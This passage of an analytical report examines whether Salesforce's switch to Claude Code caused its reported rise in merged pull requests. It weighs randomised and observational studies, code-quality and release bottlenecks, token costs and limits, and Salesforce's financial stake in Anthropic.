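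In one result relevant to Salesforce's preference for giving agents larger tasks, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits as another in the same project had about six times the odds of needing a fix. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 bug fixes by agents in Python projects and similarly found that the number of new quality problems depended mainly on how much code had changed. It also found that a project's acceptance of a fix was not a reliable sign of quality. These findings are another reason to want figures for the size of Salesforce's pull requests as well as their number.

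### How hard the code is to change

The cleanest experiment on maintainability is reassuring, but it tested older tools. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, to extend programs that others had written either with or without AI assistants. Nobody used AI for the extension. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in the time taken or the quality of the result.

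In that experiment, a person guided the assistant and the programs were small. An agent working alone in a large codebase has more opportunities to add unnecessary code, and the previous section's study of paired human and agent solutions found that agents' code was somewhat harder to build on.

For whole projects, researchers have to rely on observation. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after their first pull request from an agent, using the change in similar projects over the same months as a control. Two automatic measures rose after adoption and stayed up, even where the gain in speed faded. One was warnings from static analysis, which checks code for likely problems without running it. The other was cognitive complexity, an estimate of how hard code is to follow, which rises when a programmer puts conditions and loops inside each other.

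*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether some projects avoided this. It divided the same projects by whether their developers had saved instructions for AI tools, such as a CLAUDE.md file, alongside the code. Its lead author also led the study behind the Stanford output score.

| Projects | Static-analysis warnings | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|
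| Adopted Cursor (earlier study) | +30% | +41% |
| Adopted agents, all projects | +18% | +39% |
| Agents as first AI tool, no saved instructions | +24% | +53% |
| Agents as first AI tool, saved instructions | +14% | +27% |

Commits rose by similar amounts, 28–38%, in projects with and without instructions, but complexity rose about twice as much in those without. The instructions may not be the cause, since developers who write down their conventions are probably more careful in other ways too. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for others to test. The comparison also works only for projects where agents were the first AI tool, and Salesforce's engineers had already used Cursor and CodeGenie for a year.

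Even so, it supports Salesforce's investment in CLAUDE.md files and shared skills. It also suggests that those files reduce the problem but don't remove it, since complexity still rose by 27% in projects that had them. In a separate set of company codebases, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that developers never updated 74% of such files after first saving them. If Salesforce's code is becoming harder to maintain, the teams with the weakest files are a good place to look first.

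## Whether the agents caused the gains

Salesforce's developers very probably did produce more in April 2026 than a year earlier. In May the company also gave a reason. Salesforce wrote that adopting Claude Code as standard and removing token limits had "improved output and quality simultaneously". Put as an argument, the claim is:

1. Output per developer rose sharply between April 2025 and April 2026.
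2. The main change in that year was the move to Claude Code without token limits.
3. So that move caused the rise.

Even if Claude Code was the biggest change of the year, the conclusion that it caused the gains follows only if output would otherwise have stayed about the same. Salesforce has published nothing to support that assumption, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

### Twelve months of other changes

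The March pilot involved just over 200 of 15,000 engineers, too few to noticeably raise the company's average. Everyone else switched to Claude Code as their main tool between the end of March and 12 May. Suppose that, on an average day in April, half of the engineers had switched. If nothing else had raised output that year, those engineers would have had to merge 158% more pull requests than before to lift the company's average by 79%. An increase that large is hard to believe, because most of them already had AI tools.

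One of those tools, Cursor, had already received credit for part of the growth. In a customer story first published in January 2026, Cursor reported that "PR velocity" rose by over 30% among Salesforce developers who used its editor. Shan Appajodu, a senior vice president of engineering at Salesforce, confirms double-digit improvements in throughput in the story. The story gives no dates or comparison group, so it is no stronger evidence than Salesforce's post. But if it is even roughly right, a good part of the rise came before the pilot began.

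The models also improved. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and reviewers regarded both as large advances in coding with agents. Cursor lets developers choose among several companies' models, so an engineer who used Cursor and never Claude Code would probably still have had a much better assistant in April 2026 than a year earlier.

Management pressure is another possible cause. Salesforce's engineers knew from mid-2025 that the company was watching their use of AI. Wei and colleagues describe dashboards that recorded each person's token use and maps that showed which groups were inactive. The 90-day productivity challenge followed in spring 2026, along with training run jointly with Anthropic. Any of this could lead people to merge more pull requests, whichever agent they used.

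The effect of removing the token limits is unclear too. Only about 3% of engineers had used up their default allowance in 2025. The limits may have mattered more by 2026, because teams of agents use far more tokens than an editor does, and a limit can discourage use even before people reach it. Salesforce changed the tool and removed the limits at nearly the same time, so its figures can't separate their effects.

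A comparison group would help with nearly all of these problems. Salesforce has not published any such comparison, not even one between the pilot teams' output in March and everyone else's.

### The best case for Claude Code

A 79% rise is much too large for an ordinary year. The sudden move to remote work in 2020 raised pull requests at Microsoft by only a little over 20%. AI of some kind is the obvious explanation for most of the rise, though not necessarily the choice of agent.

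The July figures are better evidence for Claude Code than the April ones. Most engineers were already using AI tools by July 2025, so the baseline included whatever CodeGenie and Cursor had added in their first months. Merged pull requests per developer still rose by 88.1% over the following year. That rise must have come from something after the first wave of adoption, such as more skilled use of the same tools, better models, the 90-day challenge or Claude Code itself. By the start of July 2026, every engineer had also had Claude Code for at least seven weeks, compared with a few weeks at most for the April figures.

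In Salesforce's September post, Krishnaprasad claims that engineers who use agents more deeply get more done. If output rises with depth of use, that is some reason to think the agents are responsible.

But engineers who were already productive may use agents more. At the software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, early adopters opened nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues even before adoption. The heaviest quarter of users later roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but the researchers did not interpret this difference as causal. If Salesforce's most productive engineers were also the first to run teams of agents, stage 6 of its maturity curve would look more productive than stage 3 even if the agents had added nothing.

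*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) compares Microsoft engineers with themselves, so lasting differences between engineers can't explain its results. The engineers used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar agent. They merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. But an engineer's work also changes from week to week. Someone who spends a week in planning meetings will open the agent less and merge less, without one causing the other.

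Pressure alone could also hardly produce some of the output seen elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group, had three AI models estimate how long each change merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced engineer working alone without AI. On a small but growing share of contributors' days, the changes a contributor merged added up to more than 24 hours of such work. The estimates come from models, and some of those days may only reflect several days' work being merged at once. Still, pressure from a manager can't make someone do 24 hours of unaided work every day. The score Salesforce developed with Stanford probably rests on similar estimates of hours, so Salesforce could look for such days in its own data.

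### How a staggered roll-out separates the causes

A company can learn much more if it gives a tool to its teams at different times, ideally in random order. The teams still waiting go through the same holidays, deadlines and pressure from management without the tool.

Suppose the first teams to get Claude Code merged 10 pull requests per developer in February and 13 in April, while teams still waiting for it went from 10 to 11.5. The first teams' output grew by 30%, but the waiting teams' growth suggests that 15% would have happened without the tool. Dividing 1.30 by 1.15 gives 1.13, so the estimated effect of the tool is 13%. The company would repeat this comparison, called difference-in-differences, for each wave of teams and check that the groups' output had been growing at the same rate beforehand. To measure the effect of the token limits, it could keep them for half the teams in each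 wave and lift them for the rest.

Salesforce had most of what it needed to test whether the agents caused the gains: the pilot teams, thousands of engineers outside the pilot, and a data platform that covered both. It deliberately chose a mix of teams for the pilot, which was better than taking volunteers, though it was not a random sample.

Salesforce could still publish the comparison for February and March, though the result would be rough. If the standard deviation of pull request counts across engineers is as large as the average, which is plausible, the margin of error for 200 engineers is about 14 percentage points. The comparison would then detect an effect of 25% but not one of 5%. One month is also a short time to learn a new way of working. Even so, the comparison would be better evidence about Claude Code than anything Salesforce has published.

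Once everyone had the tool, Salesforce could no longer run a cleaner test. Introducing it in a few waves two or three weeks apart would have delayed engineers' access fairly little, and with 15,000 engineers the test would have given a precise answer. Salesforce may have thought the knowledge wasn't worth making engineers wait.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports a comparison of this kind, though developers there chose when to start. The company resembles Salesforce in that it set no token limits, had an old core codebase with newer services around it, and had developers who moved from Cursor to Claude Code. Its growth was also similar. Each active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

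The researchers compared each developer's change in output after starting to use AI with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. From this comparison, they linked a 1.46-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the overall 2.09-fold increase occurred among all developers at the same time. AI may have caused some of it too, for example through better models or automatic code review, but the data can't show that. The researchers therefore estimated AI's total effect at between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold.

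In compound terms, 1.46-fold growth is about half of 2.09-fold growth. If Salesforce's 79% gain divided the same way, its engineers' own use of AI, including Cursor and CodeGenie as well as Claude Code, would account for a rise of about 35%. The true share could easily be higher or lower. Two stricter statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at the other company at only 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows as people gain experience, which seems reasonable but is hard to prove.

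They also found that the benefit depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. Salesforce has both new services and a huge old codebase, so its average could combine a large gain in one with very little in the other. Separate figures for the two would be worth publishing.

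### What the controlled studies found

Random assignment is the most reliable way to keep eager early adopters from skewing the results. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known randomised trial of AI coding between February and June 2025 (METR, 2026). Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought they had been faster.

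That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took.

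METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Some also struggled to record their time, because they worked on something else while the agent was running. Timing single tasks misses much of the benefit of working this way, which Salesforce wants all its engineers to do.

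The largest randomised study, by Cui and colleagues, covers three company trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm. According to the summary in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), access to an AI assistant raised productivity by 26% on average. Junior developers got most of the gain, and senior developers who knew their codebase got little or none. The trials tested GitHub Copilot when it was mainly an autocomplete tool, so their results apply more to CodeGenie's early days than to Claude Code.

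The best evidence about agents at companies is observational. The Microsoft study is the closest match to Salesforce's situation because its engineers already had AI in their code editors before they got command-line agents, and because it covers January to April 2026. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated how many pull requests engineers who used an agent in the first full week of January would have merged without it. They based the estimate on engineers who never used either agent, after checking how the two groups' output had moved together over the previous 15 months.

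Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than the estimate, with a range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain lasted through the four months. The researchers also pretended the roll-out had happened in October 2025, when no real change had occurred, and found a reassuringly small change of −1.1%. The main weakness is that these engineers chose to start early. People who have to be told to use an agent may well gain less from it.

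The study also compared the two agents among engineers who used only one. Copilot CLI users merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used it than in weeks when they didn't. For Claude Code users, the increase was 11.4%. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. They suggest that Copilot CLI may suit Microsoft's way of working or that engineers used the two tools for different jobs. The result doesn't support the idea that Claude Code is unusually good at increasing merged pull requests, but it doesn't show that Salesforce chose the wrong tool either.

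Chen and Stratton's estimate of 23% more pull requests at companies that adopted agents is almost the same as the Microsoft result. If Claude Code had raised Salesforce's output by 24%, other causes would still have to explain a 44% rise (1.79 / 1.24 = 1.44). If Cursor had added its 30% in the same year, the two tools together would have raised output by 61%, and a further 11% from better models, training and pressure would bring the total to 79%. Salesforce could therefore have reached 79% without Claude Code causing most of the gain. The numbers come from different settings and the Cursor figure is weak, so this isn't an estimate of what happened.

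### Anthropic, Shopify and Google DeepMind

Other companies' reports have many of the same gaps. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reports that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose 67% as more of the company's staff adopted Claude Code. It gives no dates or comparison group. Anthropic calls pull requests "an incomplete measure" but a close proxy for shipping features and fixing bugs. The company published the figure to introduce a dashboard that helps customers show the same kind of gain, so it had a commercial reason to favor the measure.

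The figure is close enough to Salesforce's that a 79% rise is believable as a count. It doesn't help identify the cause, because Anthropic's engineers were getting better models over the same period too.

Anthropic has also reported a far larger number on a different measure. According to Kwa (2026), it said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, accepts that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. He calculates that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him. The assumption that the code is as concise is doubtful, given the evidence that agents write longer solutions than people do.

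In a survey by Anthropic, the company's staff reported a more modest 50% boost in productivity. They said they spent only slightly less time on each kind of task but produced considerably more. People often misjudge their own productivity, as METR's first trial showed, so the survey is weak evidence for any exact number.

Pull requests at Shopify, which makes software for online shops, reportedly rose by 200%, to three times as many as before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites Shopify among the companies pressing staff to use AI, which Shopify called "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the rise came from the tools, that pressure, hiring or smaller pull requests.

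Google DeepMind looked instead at the end product, its AI models. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). An internal index of its models' abilities had kept rising steadily. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. When the Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and organisational investment.

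Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October statement is the better evidence because it rests on a measured trend, though things may have changed since. Progress in AI research also depends on computing power in a way that building a new sales report doesn't, so DeepMind's result can't be applied directly to Salesforce. It is still a useful example of a company where AI wrote most of the code but the final product didn't improve noticeably faster.

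### Why more code brings few extra releases

Customers don't benefit from a pull request until it is released. Suppose the emailed sales report from the earlier example takes ten working days to reach them, with two spent writing the code and eight spent agreeing on what the report should contain, reviewing the change, testing it and waiting for a release. Even if an agent cut the coding time to zero, the report would still take eight days, so the team could deliver at most 25% more reports in the same time.

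In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this loss at each step for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, and studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

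| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Pull requests rose by 150%, but releases, the finished versions that people can install, rose by only 30%. The largest drop in growth comes at the first step, between lines of code and files changed. Wordy code probably contributes to that drop, along with bottlenecks.

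Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. How much extra code helps depends on the "elasticity of substitution", which measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage with code X and human effort H, both starting at 1 and given equal weight for the sake of illustration, the formula is:

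Output = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

On these assumptions, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output. A company that has already doubled its code therefore gains little from more code until its people can review, decide and release faster.

Software that reaches customers may still go unused. The same researchers looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. They found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

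Their data do not cover business software sold directly to companies, so the 30% may not apply to Salesforce. Salesforce probably has the same kind of bottleneck, though, because its reviewers were overloaded before the switch and many features in its core product have to wait for one of three releases a year. The company has also worked on the problem by using its own review tool and trying to remove steps that no longer serve a purpose. Demirer recommended roughly this approach to MIT Sloan, which reported that AI's effect on productivity depends largely on whether it also relieves the later stages.

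Salesforce has not published how many features it shipped to customers or how many of those customers used. It does publish notes on each release of its core product, so an outsider could count the new features in the summer releases of 2025 and 2026. Features vary in size as much as pull requests do, and the count wouldn't show which tool was responsible. But if developers were merging 79% more pull requests and the number of new features had grown by only 10%, customers would have good reason to ask why the extra pull requests hadn't produced more features.

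## Tokens without limits and what they cost

None of Salesforce's output figures accounts for the cost of producing the extra code. Token use is now a large enough expense that a Salesforce finance executive has discussed its effect on profit margins, and the company, which used to advise engineers to use agents freely, now advises them to use agents economically.

Anthropic charges separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. In May 2026, when Salesforce announced that it had removed its token limits, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to The Next Web's *Salesforce expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens this year* (2026). Smaller models cost a fraction of that.

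### Why agents use so many tokens

Suppose an engineer pastes the faulty date comparison from the sales report into a chat window and asks what is wrong with it. The question and code take up 2,000 tokens, and the answer takes up 500. At the May prices, the exchange costs about two cents.

Now suppose the engineer gives the whole bug to an agent, which takes 40 steps to search the project, edit the code and run the tests. The model remembers nothing between steps, so Claude Code has to send it the full context each time. If the context starts at 20,000 tokens of instructions and project information, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of file contents, test results and the model's own writing, the total input is:

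40 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 2,360,000 tokens

| | Chat question | Agent, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 2,000 | 2,360,000 |
| Output tokens | 500 | 20,000 |
| Cost of input | $0.01 | $11.80 |
| Cost of output | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Total | about $0.02 | $12.30 |

The agent uses about 950 times as many tokens as the chat. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with published research. The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (2026) reports that academics working with Google and Microsoft researchers found that agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as more basic tasks.

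Most of the $12.30 pays for the model to reread the same material, since the context never exceeds 98,000 tokens. Anthropic typically charges about a tenth of the normal input price for text it has cached from a recent request. If caching works throughout, the bug fix costs a little over $2.

A session's cost grows faster than its length. Without caching, an 80-step session would cost $40.60, more than three times as much as the 40-step one. Two separate 40-step sessions would cost $24.60. Engineers can therefore save a lot of money by starting a new session for each unrelated job.

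### The case for removing limits

Salesforce removed the limits to reduce friction and to make clear to engineers that it wanted them to use the agents. The price of an engineer's time supports the first reason. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year to employ, including benefits and overheads, and works 2,000 hours, an hour costs $125. The bug fix then costs as much as one to six minutes of the engineer's time, depending on caching. If the engineer hits a limit halfway through and spends ten minutes asking for more tokens, those ten minutes cost more than the whole fix.

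Telling engineers that tokens are unlimited matters because people limit their use when they can see it being measured. Learning to direct agents takes failed attempts, and an engineer with a small token allowance will probably use it on tasks that are sure to work.

The objection to unlimited tokens is that people have little reason to avoid waste when somebody else pays. An engineer might use the most expensive model to rename a variable, or set five agents on the same bug and throw away four of the answers. The waste gets worse if managers treat high use as a sign of enthusiasm. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that spoke to more than 50 business customers, says Salesforce, Meta and other companies began "tokenmaxxing" in 2026 by encouraging employees to use as many tokens as possible.

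Salesforce also had an internal AI leaderboard on which teams competed for small trophies, according to 404 Media. A company spokesperson said the boards were not meant to encourage competition and were unrelated to performance. Employees may not have seen it that way, since Salesforce also set them a deadline for earning AI badges. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Amazon had scrapped its own usage leaderboard.

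A few heavy users can account for much of a company's bill. Some Microsoft employees were spending $10,000 to $28,000 a month on tokens, against a median of $300 in a small sample of workers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use*. High spending isn't proof of waste, since a big migration might easily justify $28,000. But a company that has removed its limits needs another way to distinguish useful work from an agent stuck in a loop.

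### Benioff's $300 million

A few days after the May announcement, Benioff said on the All-In podcast that he would "probably use $300 million of Anthropic this year", Quartz reported. He gave coding as the main use. Neither company had confirmed the figure in official disclosures, so it is best read as his rough forecast.

Benioff's estimate of $300 million in spending on Anthropic in 2026 works out to $20,000 for each of 15,000 engineers, or about $1,670 a month. This is an upper-end figure because it assigns the whole bill to engineers, and some of the tokens go to other staff. Salesforce's Slackbot assistant also runs on Claude, and Benioff did not say whether his estimate included it.

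A full year without limits could cost more, though, because most engineers got Claude Code as their main tool only in April or May. If nearly all of the $300 million was spent in the eight months from May to December, each engineer would be using tokens at a rate of $30,000 a year. Neither figure includes what Salesforce pays for Cursor or for OpenAI's models.

To cover its tokens, an engineer's use of agents has to save a share of working time equal to the token bill divided by the cost of employment:

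| Annual cost of employing an engineer | Time to save at $20,000 in tokens | Time to save at $30,000 in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 20% | 30% |
| $150,000 | 13% | 20% |
| $250,000 | 8% | 12% |
| $400,000 | 5% | 7.5% |

At $250,000, the engineer has to save just over three hours in a 40-hour week. That seems achievable, but the threshold is much higher where salaries are lower. it-daily's *Salesforce: Claude Usage Responsible for Muted Margin Forecast* reports that the research firm Gartner expects AI coding assistants could soon cost more than a developer's salary in some regions.

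The saved time also has to produce something useful. Microsoft's engineers merged about 24% more pull requests after adopting agents. If the additional pull requests were worth as much as the old ones, that would be three times the 8% increase needed to cover the bill at $250,000. But in the GitHub data from Demirer and colleagues, releases rose only a fifth as much as pull requests. If the same ratio held at Microsoft, 24% more pull requests would mean roughly 5% more finished software, which would not cover the bill. This comparison is crude because the settings are very different, but it shows how much the return on agents depends on what reaches customers.

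Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, called the company's token spending "harder to justify", according to the Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’*. He said it was very hard to link usage statistics to, for example, 25% more useful features for consumers.

Salesforce can afford the tokens. It expects revenue of at least $46.25 billion in its current financial year, so $300 million is about 0.65% of sales, though that is still enough for investors to notice. At a Deutsche Bank conference around the start of September, Mike Spencer, the deputy chief financial officer, said Salesforce had not raised its profit margin forecast for the year partly because it had to absorb some of the token costs. He said the change began about six months earlier, when "we turned Claude loose in our R&D cycle". In its headline, it-daily blamed Claude for the unchanged forecast, which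 is a stronger claim than Spencer made.

Despite these costs, Salesforce's operating margin rose to 22.8% in the quarter to the end of October, from 21.3% a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). That figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't show whether the agents paid for themselves in engineering.

### Six ways to use fewer tokens

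By September, Salesforce was describing token saving as "an engineering discipline". Krishnaprasad listed six levers that engineers can use. The right-hand column applies them to the emailed sales report:

| Lever | What the engineer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context hygiene | Clears, condenses or branches a session when its history stops being useful | Clears the session after finishing the email template and before starting on access rules |
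| Skill libraries | Saves common instructions as skills | Uses the skill for scheduled jobs, so the agent needn't work out the naming rules again |
| Model selection | Uses cheaper models for routine work | Has a small model update the help text |
| Effort calibration | Saves high-effort modes for ambiguous, complex or high-stakes decisions | Asks for more reasoning about who may see regional figures than about the button's colour |
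| Tool selection | Uses focused search tools | Retrieves the one function that checks access, instead of loading the whole folder |
| Task decomposition | Splits work among subagents with their own limited contexts | Gives the scheduler and the settings page to different subagents |

Krishnaprasad argued that saving tokens also speeds up the agent's responses and limits the decline in quality over long sessions. If the agent has tried three versions of the time-zone conversion and abandoned two, all three are still in its context, along with the error messages. When the engineer later asks for a change to "the conversion", the agent may pick up a detail from a version that didn't work. Starting a new session with only the final version removes that risk.

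This is a good reason to believe Krishnaprasad's report that engineers who manage context well get better results, but he published no measurements of the effect on quality. The better results may also come from skill, since the best engineers may be the ones who keep their sessions tidy. An agent with too little context can fail just as badly, like the one that took "7 a.m." to mean the server's time.

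A vice president at Salesforce made a similar argument about customers' agents in Fortune (2026), estimating that putting uncurated data into a prompt uses five to ten times as many tokens as necessary. The vice president proposed using data management software from Informatica, which Salesforce owns. The reasoning is plausible, but the estimate deserves some scepticism because Salesforce sells the proposed remedy.

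Task decomposition is the practice most likely to raise the bill. Each subagent's small context makes its steps cheaper, but the subagent must load its own instructions and may read files that another agent has already read. Twenty agents can easily use more tokens than one, even if each uses them efficiently. Salesforce wants all its engineers to direct teams of agents, so its productivity goal partly conflicts with its cost goal.

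### What the savings figures show

Salesforce reported that its largest percentage saving across engineering came from automatic compaction. Claude Code condensed a session's history whenever the context reached 200,000 tokens, which cut "all-engineering spend" by 24.8%, sustained over three weeks. Before caching, each further step in an 800,000-token session would cost $4 in input, compared with $1 at 200,000 tokens and less after compaction.

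Cheaper default models saved Salesforce $864,000 in their first week. If the $300 million were spread evenly over the year, Salesforce would spend about $5.8 million a week on Anthropic, and the saving would be roughly 15%. At the higher rate of spending from May onwards, it would be closer to 10%. Saving $864,000 every week would add up to $45 million over a year, but one week is a poor basis for a forecast. Engineers may switch back to the best model after a cheaper one disappoints them a few times.

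The two savings can't be added together, because compacting a long session saves less money if Salesforce has already moved it to a cheaper model. Krishnaprasad did not say in which order Salesforce made the changes or how it calculated what it would otherwise have spent.

He reported a third saving, of 70% or more of the tokens, from "optimized prompting modes" in selected cases. This is the only one of the three that he said caused no measurable drop in quality. The other two could be judged by comparing the share of tasks that agents completed correctly before and after the change. If a cheaper model costs a fifth as much but fails one time in five, and an expensive model then redoes the failed jobs, Salesforce still saves 60% on tokens. But if each failure also takes 15 minutes of an engineer's time, at $125 an hour, the failures add an average of $6.25 per job, which is more than the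 entire cost of the bug fix with caching.

The compaction figure also bears on the objection to unlimited use. If Salesforce lost nothing by cutting its engineering spend by a quarter, then a quarter of the spending had been unnecessary. The software had been letting contexts grow, and few people watch the size of a context while fixing a bug, so the engineers had not been unreasonable. Salesforce got these savings mainly by changing defaults, so they are weak evidence that engineers had learned to manage tokens. Changing defaults is still a good way to save money, because it doesn't require 15,000 people to remember anything or stop work at a limit.

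Spencer described the same approach from the finance side, saying that an older, cheaper model was good enough for the vast majority of tasks and that only some demanding software work needed the latest one. On the podcast in May, Benioff had similarly called for an "intermediary layer" that would send complex requests to a model like Claude and simple ones to smaller models.

### The November budgets

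In November, Salesforce set monthly token budgets for some of its staff. Business Insider reported on a memo from Miguel Milano, the chief operating officer, and Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) described its terms:

| Staff | Monthly budget |
|---|---|
| Technical roles in sales | $1,000 |
| Technical roles in customer success and services | $500 |
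| Sellers and other non-technical roles | $100 |

Staff get an alert in Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging product, as they approach their spending limit. They can exceed it by up to 20% with approval from a second-line manager. Spending up to three times the limit requires a written case for the return on the extra spending, and anything beyond that needs approval from the head of the organisation and from finance. A seller who wants $300 instead of $100 therefore has to justify the extra $200, and preparing the case could easily take more than $200 worth of working time.

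Milano wrote that some individuals had spent thousands of dollars a month in the previous quarter, but that even heavy users typically spent under $100. If so, the budgets will affect few people and may be useful mainly for catching extreme cases. Milano also reported that a team that had tried the limits was well under budget by the second month "with no drop in output". One team over two months is weak evidence, and he did not say how the team measured output. If most of its members were already spending less than their limits, they would have had no reason to produce less.

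A Salesforce spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had no companywide individual token budgets and that team leaders managed their own use of AI. This is compatible with the memo, which applies to "every role" in three organisations: Sales, Customer Success, and Professional Services and Forward Deployed Engineering. Headlines such as Kervin's *Salesforce sets monthly AI spending limits by job role* (2026) could give the impression that the limits cover everybody.

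The memo does not cover the core engineering organisation, whose token limits Salesforce removed in the spring. It does cover forward deployed engineers, who write code as they build systems alongside customers. It is unclear whether the core engineers now have limits again. The spokesperson's answer leaves their leaders free to set them, and Salesforce already has the software to do so. DevBar, the tool that sends the budget alerts, appears to be the "Dev Bar" that Krishnaprasad described in September as helping engineers move between tools and models.

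Salesforce seems unlikely to return to its 2025 limits, at least at the levels in the memo. Benioff's estimate implies an average of about $1,670 a month, well above even the $1,000 tier. With a $500 budget, many engineers could not work the way Salesforce has spent the year teaching them to.

### Limits at other companies

Other large employers of software engineers also introduced limits in 2026, at very different levels. The last column gives each limit as a monthly amount for comparison.

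| Company | Limit | Who it applies to | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | $200 a week | Staff | about $870 |
| Uber | $1,500 a month | Employees | $1,500 |
| JPMorgan | $2,000 a month | Some Claude Code users | $2,000 |
| Coinbase | $500 to $5,000 a week | Some staff | about $2,200 to $21,700 |

Kay reported in *Tesla Caps Employee AI Spend at $200 per Week After Adoption Push* that Tesla's software engineers had often used thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a week before the limit took effect on 6 July. Employees need approval to exceed the limit. Constantin also lists Meta and AT&T among the companies that capped use. But SemiAnalysis considers the widely reported reactions at Meta and Uber overstated, and attributes them to poor incentives that it did not find at other companies. It found that budgets had become normal, ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month,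 with no agreement on the right amount.

That lack of agreement makes sense, because a bank employee who uses an agent twice a week and an engineer running a migration need very different amounts. A single limit is bound to be too loose for one or too tight for the other. Coinbase's range, which depends on role and seniority, and Salesforce's approval steps both partly address this.

The reasons for the change were similar at most companies. The Information's *Is an AI Price War Brewing?* attributes the surge in token use to the move from simple chatbots to multi-step agents, and reports that companies responded by capping use, sending work to cheaper models and renegotiating contracts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called cost a "huge issue" for customers in 2026 and said it had never come up the year before.

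### Customer, investor, partner and competitor

Salesforce, which publicly praises Claude Code, is also an investor in its maker, Anthropic. It has invested more than $300 million since early 2023 and owns about 1% of the company. That stake was worth about $3.8 billion on paper at the $380 billion valuation The Next Web gave for Anthropic in May. Benioff has said Salesforce turned to Anthropic after Microsoft blocked it from investing in OpenAI.

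The stake gives Salesforce little reason to waste tokens. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $30 billion a year by the end of March, so investors were valuing it at nearly 13 times its revenue. At that multiple, $300 million in spending by Salesforce would add about $3.8 billion to Anthropic's value but only $38 million to the value of Salesforce's share, a paper gain of about 13 cents for each dollar spent.

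Salesforce has a stronger reason to help Anthropic look good to other customers. A 10% rise in Anthropic's valuation would be worth $380 million to Salesforce, more than its estimated token bill for the year. SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce scoffs at SaaSpocalypse fears with a crushing earnings beat* (2026) reports that Salesforce's net income rose 87% to $3.53 billion in the quarter to the end of July, helped by more than $2.6 billion in gains on its strategic investments. The Anthropic stake probably accounts for a good part of those gains. This is a reason to want the counts behind Salesforce's engineering figures, though it doesn't mean the figures are false.

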